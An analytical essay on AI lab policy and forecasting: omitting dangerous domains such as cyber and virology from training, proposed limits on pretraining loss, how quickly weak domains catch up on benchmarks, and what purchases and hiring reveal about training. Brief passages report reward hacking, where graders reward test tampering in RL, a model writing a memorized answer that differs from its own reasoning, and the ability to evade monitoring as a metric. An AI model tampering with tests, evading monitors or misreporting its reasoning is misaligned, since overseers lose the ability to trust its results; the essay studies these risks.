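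A model trained without a fact may still be able to look it up, since filtering the training data doesn't stop the model from using information in its prompt. A company that runs the model itself can screen search results as well as user requests, so an attacker has to get the missing material past another check. Open-weight models lack this protection because their users can connect any search tool they like. For those models, omission mainly protects against people who don't know what to search for.

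Omission also takes a tool away from defenders, and in this respect it is worse than blocking. Anthropic can lift its blocks for security workers through its Cyber Verification Program, but that can't give Opus 5 practice it never had. Approved users who need the full skill have to use Mythos 5, so the company has to maintain a second model for them. Removable modules of the kind Roland and colleagues tested would avoid this, if they work at frontier scale. Defenders lost little with Opus 5, because it remained good at finding flaws in source code. Filtering viral data does more harm, because the same predictions about viral proteins can help people design vaccines.

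Another lab may supply whatever one lab omits. OpenAI made a similar argument when it released gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible and found that on most biology evaluations, at least one existing open model scored nearly as well without such tuning (OpenAI, 2025). The company concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It did not report results for a version of gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, so outsiders cannot tell how much filtering contributed.

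One objection is that leaving a domain out of one lab's training protects almost nobody if equally capable models are already available. The objection is weaker if that lab is ahead, because omission then delays when anyone can get the skill. It is also weaker if competing labs' models have classifiers. But an open-weight model with the same skill removes most of the remaining benefit of omission, because its users can switch the safeguards off.

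The final objection is that outsiders can't verify an omission. Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit EleutherAI and helped write *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that large labs could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it." She said they keep pretraining secret because of competition and copyright risks. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 is just as hard to check without a definition of a cyber task.

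Tests can show that a skill is weak but not why. Fine-tuning would help an auditor find the reason, because a model trained to suppress its knowledge of a subject recovers it much faster than a model that never learned it. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model. For a private model, the lab would have to let an auditor fine-tune it or inspect the training data. Neither method would work well for cybersecurity, because a strong coding model might pick up the missing skill quickly even if the lab really had left the subject out of training.

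### Limits on a domain and limits on everything

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting general ability instead. Labs would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after meeting a set milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Lower perplexity means better text prediction, so a perplexity limit would be a floor for new models.

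A general limit appeals to those worried about omission because it doesn't require a lab to know in advance which skills are dangerous or to draw a line between defensive and offensive coding. It also restrains skills that arise through transfer, as Opus 5's did. But it holds back useful abilities along with harmful ones, while a limit on virology doesn't affect most customers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows the OpenAI models he used as examples, with figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version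 of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit on loss would also have barely distinguished Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses even though their scores rose from 130 to 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrain labs more now than it would have in 2024.

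Kaplan also argues that labs could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. To a lesser degree, a lab could do the same by leaving out a subject its customers don't care about. The model would score worse on test text about that subject, which could keep it within the limit while it stayed just as strong elsewhere.

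The third drawback, which bears most directly on the choice of domains, is that labs barred from improving pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning (RL), which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. If a grader gives full marks to an attempt that tampered with the test, training makes tampering more likely. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article.

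Such a shift would probably also make models' abilities more uneven, if gains from reinforcement learning stay as close to the trained domains as they did in smaller models. A limit on loss alone would still let a lab buy and train on thousands of cybersecurity environments, so a general limit would make limits on particular domains more useful. The two kinds of limit would also cover different stages of training, since an auditor can inspect a list of RL environments without measuring loss.

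Under a cap on loss, labs could keep discovering better training methods and use them all at once when the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and Lorica (2026) raises the same problem in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues still favor the cap because a temporary delay gives more time for safety work and labs could add further limits later. Omission also creates an overhang, often one that labs could use up with few resources.

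Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that post-training alone could turn current pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger models despite the cap. A corresponding limit on training domains would exclude AI research, but it would probably have the same weakness as Anthropic's cyber policy, because AI research draws on the coding and mathematics that labs most want to improve.

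Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the labs would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. They could also check whether a lab had left out the domains it said it had, which would answer Biderman's complaint with little extra work.

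### When omission buys safety, and for how long

Omission works best for a subject made up of specific facts that the rest of the training data doesn't contain and that an attacker would struggle to collect. The lab must also be ahead of its competitors, since otherwise people can get the same skill elsewhere. Weapons-related biology comes closer to meeting these conditions than cybersecurity does.

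| What the lab leaves out | What ends the protection | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, private model | Better general coding, or another lab's model | Months |
| Hazardous biology, private model | Users supply the text, or the lab restores the subject | As long as the policy holds, though less against agents that can search |
| Hazardous biology, open-weight model | Someone gathers good text and fine-tunes the model | Until someone with the expertise tries |
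| Viral sequences, open biological model | Someone fine-tunes the model on public sequences | Probably days or weeks for a skilled person |

These durations are rough estimates, and the cybersecurity figure has the most direct evidence. Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests two months after Opus 5 came out, whether or not Anthropic had kept the policy. Restricted access lasted about as long. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-class model, with safeguards, less than three months after limiting such a model to a handful of organizations. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

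The estimates for biology could be too optimistic for much larger models, which might learn a subject from the little text that a filter misses. Tiered access to new data would help, because material that never reaches the public web can't get through a filter.

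## How quickly neglected domains catch up

Leaving a domain out of training protects people only until models become good at it anyway. A forecaster who spots a weakness in today's models also needs to know how long it will last. Fill-in time is how long frontier models take to go from a stated low score to a stated high score in a domain, and it depends heavily on which scores are chosen. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions, the best verified score took about five months to rise from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, but nearly all of that rise came in the last two months.

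Before training can improve models in a neglected domain, someone has to notice the weakness and build tasks or collect data for it. A lab then has to train and release a model.

### How long each step takes

The hardest step for outsiders to date is when a lab notices a weakness, because the lab may know about it long before anyone publishes it. Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI showed in November 2025 that Claude models were relatively weak at advanced mathematics, but Anthropic had presumably seen similar scores earlier.

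A lab can skip building tasks if someone has already published them. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an older test from the organization behind ARC-AGI-3. A lab can also buy tasks from a company such as Surge AI. Building tasks probably takes longest when they need rare expertise or when nobody can write a reliable grader, but labs rarely publish how long it takes.

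Training on the new tasks can be quick. The Olmo 3 team's extra round of reinforcement learning took 21 days, and small models relearned an omitted subject with less than 3 percent of their pretraining compute. Adding a domain through pretraining is slower. The public web text used for Opus 4.5 ended in May 2025, and Anthropic released the model six months later. Text first published online in those months could have reached the model only by another route, such as post-training.

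Releasing a model adds further delay. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. The general public didn't get a model of that class until June.

Catching up in a neglected domain would take at least roughly two months, based on Olmo 3's three weeks of reinforcement learning and six weeks between a model's first internal use and its announcement. This excludes the time needed to notice the weakness and build tasks. The estimate is rough because a frontier lab's training run may be much longer than Olmo 3's, and another lab may take less than six weeks to release a model.

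### Domains that filled in quickly

The table lists cases where both dates are known. The months are counted between public results or releases, so they can leave out work a lab did beforehand.

| Domain and test | Earlier result | Later result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | Under 1%, best model at launch, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 8 |
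| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 18 |
| Desktop computer use, Claude models only (OSWorld) | 44.4%, Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 79.6%, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 |
| Mathematical proofs, Claude models only (USAMO 2026) | 42.3%, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 97.6%, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 2 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, rival lab | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 at about the same level, spring 2026 | About 1 |

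The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the November 2026 scores on both ARC tests come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the new models.

USAMO, a mathematics olympiad for American high-school students, has six problems that require written proofs. The 2026 contest took place in March, after Mythos Preview's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the solutions. Anthropic had three language models grade each proof and kept the lowest score. Two of the judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no faults in 58 of the 60 solutions. MathArena, whose grading method Anthropic followed, measured 47.0 percent for Opus 4.6, slightly more than Anthropic's 42.3 percent.

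Claude was weak at these proofs only by comparison with its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent on the same contest, so current methods could already produce this skill. The two months between the Claude releases are also a poor measure of how long the improvement took, because Anthropic was probably developing both models at the same time. It was already using an early Mythos Preview in February, the month it released Opus 4.6.

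The cybersecurity case, in which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, has a similar problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, whose last logged update was on May 8, lists GPT-5.5 among recent models that METR had not yet measured, so GPT-5.5 had been released by then. If a lab needs at least about two months to train and release a response, OpenAI couldn't have been responding to Anthropic's announcement of April 7. It must have been improving these skills already, through either cyber tasks or general progress. Short gaps between rivals mostly show that they were working in parallel.

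### The pace on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has the best series of dated scores. At each step, the model gets a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of legal actions. It has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people took on their first try, and 100 percent means finishing every level in no more actions than they did.

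A percentage can't rise at a steady rate for long, because it can't exceed 100. Forecasters therefore often use log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. A rise from 1 percent to 79 percent takes the log-odds from −4.60 to 1.32, a gain of about 5.9, or 0.74 a month over eight months. If that rate continued, the best score would reach about 94 percent in January 2027.

The intermediate results show why such a forecast is unreliable. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores for March and July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September score.

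| Month in 2026 | Best score | Log-odds | Gain per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.51% | −5.27 | – |
| July | 7.78% | −2.47 | 0.70 |
| September | 62.7% | 0.52 | 1.50 |
| November | 79% | 1.32 | 0.40 |

Extending the March–July rate would have predicted 25 percent for September, far below the actual 62.7 percent. Extending the July–September rate would have predicted 97 percent for November, when the best standard score was 79 percent. The rate also depends heavily on the starting score. Using the exact 0.51 percent instead of 1 percent raises the eight-month average from 0.74 to 0.82 a month, although half a point hardly matters to users of the models.

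Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its notes and tools. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with OpenAI's harness. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness in November and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

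Zeng and colleagues got a larger improvement without retraining any model. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. On the public set of games, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 95.4 percent. That is a gain of 4.9 log-odds units, most of what frontier models gained on the standard test in eight months. The result is somewhat inflated, because when the model did badly on a game, the team reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Developers can also study the public games in advance, unlike the semi-private ones used for the official results.

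Even so, a gain that large suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol already had most of the skills the games require and needed help combining them. This kind of weakness can disappear as soon as someone writes better software around the model, whereas teaching it a missing subject would take months of data collection and training.

### Targeted training and general progress

A neglected domain can also catch up because models improve at everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate of this effect. Its formula implies that each point of general capability raises the log-odds of a benchmark score by that benchmark's slope. Frontier models gain about 14 points a year, and the slope for the original ARC-AGI puzzle test is 0.21, so general progress alone would raise the log-odds by 0.21 × 14/12, or about 0.25, a month.

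At that pace, going from 1 to 79 percent would take about two years. On ARC-AGI-3 it took eight months, and ARC-AGI-2 scores gained 0.37 a month between May 2025 and November 2026. Both were faster than estimated, which suggests that something besides the general trend contributed. But the newer tests may have steeper slopes than the original, and general progress may have sped up in 2026. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, such as WeirdML, the same gain would take more than five years.

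Comparing a model's gains across several tests gives another clue. The next table uses scores that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 4.0 |
| GraphWalks (tracing links through very long inputs) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.3 |
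| SWE-bench Pro (harder software) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 40.0% | 56.8% | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.4 |

The gain on proofs is more than twice the next largest. Extra work on mathematics could explain this, but so could the length of proofs, because small gains in the reliability of each step compound over many steps, as they do in software exploits. Epoch AI had already rated Opus 4.6's mathematics within one point of its general level, so the model's weakness may have been specific to long proofs.

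Opus 4.5 offers a clearer test because Anthropic disclosed which puzzles it had used in training. It trained the model on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including the public test set, and did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. (The first version of the system card wrongly listed only the public training puzzles.) On puzzles the model had not trained on, Opus 4.5 scored 80.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, scored 13.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

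Opus 4.5 gained 1.3 units of log-odds over Sonnet 4.5 on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 on graduate science questions, software repair, command-line work and computer use. Practice on the older ARC-AGI puzzles probably helped with the newer ones, which also use colored grids and a few worked examples. The evidence is not conclusive, because Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, and the comparison would mean little if Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the same puzzles. Opus 4.5 also gained 0.75 on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, so its fast improvement was not limited to puzzles. To isolate the effect of the puzzles, Anthropic would have to train a copy of Opus 4.5 without them.

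Targeted work outside the large labs can quickly improve performance on a narrow task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 percent to 91.25 percent in a year. The winning systems are open source and can run offline. Entrants designed them for this kind of puzzle, though better open models may also have helped.

### METR's comparison of domains

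Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because 50 percent may be much harder to reach on one than on another. METR instead compares domains by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. METR's main measurements cover software and research tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), also from METR, estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks and separately analyzes Tesla's self-driving data.

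Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses, their model is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *h* is the model's time horizon and *t* is how long the task takes a person. The slope *β* determines how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. With METR's typical slope of 0.6 and a horizon of 100 minutes, a model would complete a 25-minute task 77 percent of the time and a 200-minute task 35 percent of the time.

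METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for programming, mathematics contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate, so computer use was improving but not catching up with programming. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, which at four months each puts computer use about two years behind, in agreement with METR's own estimate.

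Models have since matched human performance on OSWorld, a test of computer use. People completed 72 percent of its tasks in the original study. Opus 4.6 scored 72.7 percent in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 79.6 percent in April. From Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, scores rose by about 0.2 log-odds a month, close to the 0.25 estimated above for general progress on a steep benchmark. Labs may therefore have needed little special effort to improve computer use, although they sell computer-using agents and have an obvious reason to train for it.

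Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR found that the average time between failures of Tesla's system took about 20 months to double. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest software figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. If both rates held for 20 months, the software horizon would grow about 47-fold while Tesla's average time between failures doubled.

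The same proportional increase in a time horizon can be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were almost as easy for the models as tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If other domains behave like software, models could improve quickly on short tasks in a weak domain and then slow down as the tasks get longer.

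### Domains that have been slow

The clearest cases of slow catch-up involve judgment. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models scored around chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

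With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the original result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The rerun therefore doesn't show that models are getting worse, but it suggests that large gains elsewhere, including in AI research tasks with clear answers, brought little or no improvement in this kind of judgment. Three months is a short time, though, and labs may not have tried to train models for that judgment.

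METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the staff who scored them considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too.

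Professional work has similar problems even when it looks like programming. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. A program can pass its tests and still be unusable because it lacks documentation or doesn't fit the rest of a project.

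*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, task horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google. If real work improved at METR's latest rate, it would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. But the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so work inside companies may be falling further behind. The exact ratios are doubtful because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated rather than measured.

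Low-resource languages present a different obstacle because they have little written text online. Grading an answer may be easy, but a lab can't quickly collect text that nobody has written, and repeating a small collection many times gives diminishing returns. There is little good evidence on how quickly models improve in these languages. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's output quality varies by language, but its main multilingual result, on the MMMLU test, is an average over 14 languages, which can hide a weak one. Claude models rose on that test from 89.5 percent with Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to 92.7 percent with Mythos Preview in April 2026. This is only about 0.05 log-odds a month, but scores were already high, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can limit measured gains near the top.

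### Why the known cases are mostly fast

A domain with a famous benchmark is no longer neglected. By the time the first ARC-AGI-3 scores were published, someone had noticed the weakness, built the games and written the grader. ARC Prize also ran a competition with prize money. The eight months therefore leave out much of the process for a neglected domain, including the years when models would have failed at such games but nobody was testing them.

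METR raises the same concern about its own comparison. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning, and researchers may choose domains where they expect progress soon. Most of the nine benchmarks cover things AI is relatively good at. They hardly test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

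Estimating catch-up time only from domains with well-known benchmarks can be misleading. Suppose models are weak in ten domains. Two get well-known benchmarks and catch up after eight months, while the other eight take five years. Anyone who studies only the first two will estimate eight months, but the average across all ten is just over four years.

Public benchmarks can also leak into training data. Anthropic found rephrased AIME questions and solutions in Opus 4.5's training data despite trying to remove them. In one case, the model's reasoning led to one answer, but it wrote down a different, correct one. Some of the apparent progress on a well-known test may come from memorized answers, even if the lab never chose to train on that test.

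Researchers could better estimate how quickly neglected domains catch up by listing the domains where models are weak on a fixed date and tracking all of them, including those that never get a popular benchmark. A list dated November 2026 could include designing evaluations, judging research proposals and scoring philosophical arguments. Publishing the scores would still draw attention to those domains, so researchers would need to keep part of the list private to learn how fast a domain improves when nobody is trying to improve it.

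## How forecasters can infer what a lab is training for

Labs rarely disclose which domains they are training their next model on. But they choose domains for fairly predictable reasons, and they leave public traces when they buy tasks, hire experts and sell products. A forecaster can combine those traces with benchmark scores to guess where a lab's models will improve next.

### Why labs favor some domains

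In his essay *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy argues that AI will most easily automate tasks that a model can practice. For a model to practice a task, the lab must be able to start a fresh attempt, run many attempts, and score each one automatically. Running a restaurant for a year meets none of these requirements, but fixing a bug meets all three, because a lab can restore the original files, run thousands of copies, and grade each one with the project's tests.

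Even when a skill is easy to grade, a lab needs a reason to train for it. In the Sequoia talk, Karpathy guessed that many gradable tasks never enter training because they aren't worth much money. Labs can also be motivated by embarrassment. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", and labs fixed this even though nobody pays for letter counting.

Coding is easy to grade and pays well. According to the investment firm InterCapital, annualized revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's total revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

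Labs also want models that can help build the next model. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core business plan is AI that improves AI. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. These goals give both companies a reason to train on programming and machine-learning research even if customers stopped asking for more.

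Competition pushes labs to improve on the same tests. Google launched Gemini 3 with a table showing the best score on nineteen benchmarks, and a rival that trails on one of them has an obvious target for improvement.

Forecasters can make a first guess from these incentives alone. Office software work is valuable and fairly easy to grade, so it should attract a lot of training. Judging philosophical arguments is neither, so it should attract less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects models to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years, but is less sure about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel (Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*).

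### The market for training tasks

What labs buy is the most direct signal of what they are training for. Early in 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews for Epoch AI with 18 people at labs and at companies that sell RL environments. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though an unusually complex software task can cost $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

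Mathematics and coding were the first training domains, and coding remains in heavy demand. Enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, making pivot tables and updating customer records, have become a major growth area. One interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking."

The prices partly reflect how hard it is to make good tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes SWE-rebench, a public project that turns past software changes into coding tasks. The project started with 450,000 proposed changes and kept those that had been accepted, were well described and came with tests. It then ran the tests to confirm that at least one failed before the change and passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed startups just for their private code,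 which can be turned into tasks the same way.

Estimates of Anthropic's spending on RL environments vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts its spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, but that covers only contracts signed in 2025 with vendors focused on coding and computer use. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Even at $2,000 a task, $50 million would buy 25,000, slightly more than the 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub that DeepSeek used to train V3.2.

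Buying patterns can also show which domains each lab favors. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a browser. They say Anthropic is the first customer of dozens of new environment companies, and that it focuses on coding, gives computer use high priority and is increasing its work in biology. Google's teams buy separately, mostly for coding and computer use.

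Purchases have several weaknesses as a signal:

- **Labs may not use what they buy.** Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, describes labs testing whether purchased data helps and blacklisting vendors whose data turns out to be a mess. Buyers can also use environments for benchmarks, although an employee at one startup put requests for training at 10 to 20 times those for benchmarks.
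- **Totals hide the domains.** EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with US data firms. There is no separate figure for RL environments, let alone for subjects.
- **Labs build sensitive tasks themselves.** Barber and Denain list keeping priorities confidential among the reasons, along with avoiding vendors' margins and having expertise in subjects such as AI research. A low level of outside spending on AI research tasks therefore says little about how much a lab trains on them.

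### Hiring and acquisitions

Job advertisements appear earlier than most spending reports and often name a profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. Experts hired for this work write tasks, solutions, and grading criteria, and sometimes grade answers, so many new advertisements for lawyers suggest that someone is preparing legal training data.

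It is harder to tell which company the experts are working for, because they often work through a middleman such as Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that about 91 percent of Mercor's $614 million in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop AI models. But Mercor's investor material also lists Citi and other financial firms as clients, so an advertisement for finance experts could be for a bank testing its own system. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also wants more Chinese model developers as clients. Advertisements in a lab's own name are much more informative, such as those xAI has run for AI tutors since its launch.

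Acquisitions are a rarer source of evidence. After Meta bought a large stake in the data company Scale AI in 2025, several other labs mostly stopped using Scale. Kourabi and Patel say those labs wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they demanded most, which suggests that labs consider their purchases revealing. The deal showed that Meta wanted better training data, but not for which domains. An acquisition by a supplier reveals even less about any one lab. For example, Mercor bought Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents (Riley, 2026). The purchase shows where Mercor expects demand, but Mercor sells to many labs.

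### Launch benchmarks, system cards and revenue

The benchmarks in a launch announcement show what a lab wants people to notice. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, presents MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with models of similar size on science, mathematics and coding. But launch tables are selective, because a lab can choose which results to feature after seeing the scores. A table as broad as Google's, which lists nineteen benchmarks, also reveals little about a lab's focus.

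A lab that stops reporting a coding benchmark has not necessarily shifted its training away from coding. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. According to Huxiu, an audit had found substantial flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it checked (59.4 percent), which is a good reason to drop the test whatever the company's priorities. PitchBook (2026) still lists a GPT-5.5 score on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

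Labs occasionally state in system cards what they trained a model on. Anthropic disclosed that it trained Opus 4.5 on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and that it did not specifically train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Yet Opus 5 was far better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so a forecaster who expected it to be weak at them because of that disclosure would have been wrong. A card's failure to mention a domain is even less informative, because cards don't follow a fixed list of domains.

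Product revenue shows where a lab has a reason to invest, but it also reflects what the lab's models already do well, since people buy coding tools that work. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth to coding and, more recently, to the cybersecurity skills of its Mythos model. Yet around the same time, Anthropic was leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, when a forecaster looking only at revenue would have expected it to include them.

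### What disclosure laws reveal

Two laws require companies to describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must cover the main public datasets, the most heavily scraped websites, and whether the company used licensed data, user data or text from other models. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of scraped websites by amount of content. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level description of the datasets, including their sources, their approximate size and how they serve the system's purpose.

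A list of websites can hint at the subjects a lab is training for, especially if many legal databases or mathematics forums appear near the top. But neither law requires labs to disclose the share of each subject, the number of times the model trained on each source, or a list of reinforcement learning (RL) environments. The Olmo 3 team, for example, raised the share of code mainly by repeating it, which would not change a list of sources. Such a list would also be unlikely to show whether a lab had left cyber tasks out of RL.

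The summaries also come late, because a company publishes them when it releases a model, and by then outsiders can test the model directly. They may help forecasters predict the next model's abilities if the lab reuses its data. Models that a lab keeps for internal use generally fall outside both laws. For now, these summaries should change a forecast about a particular domain very little.

### Combining scores with other signals

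Since each signal is weak alone, a forecaster needs a consistent way to combine them:

1. **Calculate residuals by domain.** The residual is a model's score minus the score its general capability predicts. Use at least two benchmarks per domain and compare models at similar reasoning settings. One benchmark may reflect practice on that test, and Huxiu mentions reports of companies buying questions to climb leaderboards.
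2. **Check whether the pattern persists.** Compare several releases of similar size, so that a change from a large model to a small one doesn't look like a change of focus.
3. **Compare the residuals with dated signals.** Record when each purchase, advertisement or statement became public and which lab it concerns. Count stories that repeat the same original report only once. The $1 billion Anthropic figure appears in many articles but comes from one report.
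4. **Update the forecast, then score it.** Write down a probability before the next release and check it afterward. Without a record, it is easy to remember only the signals that worked.

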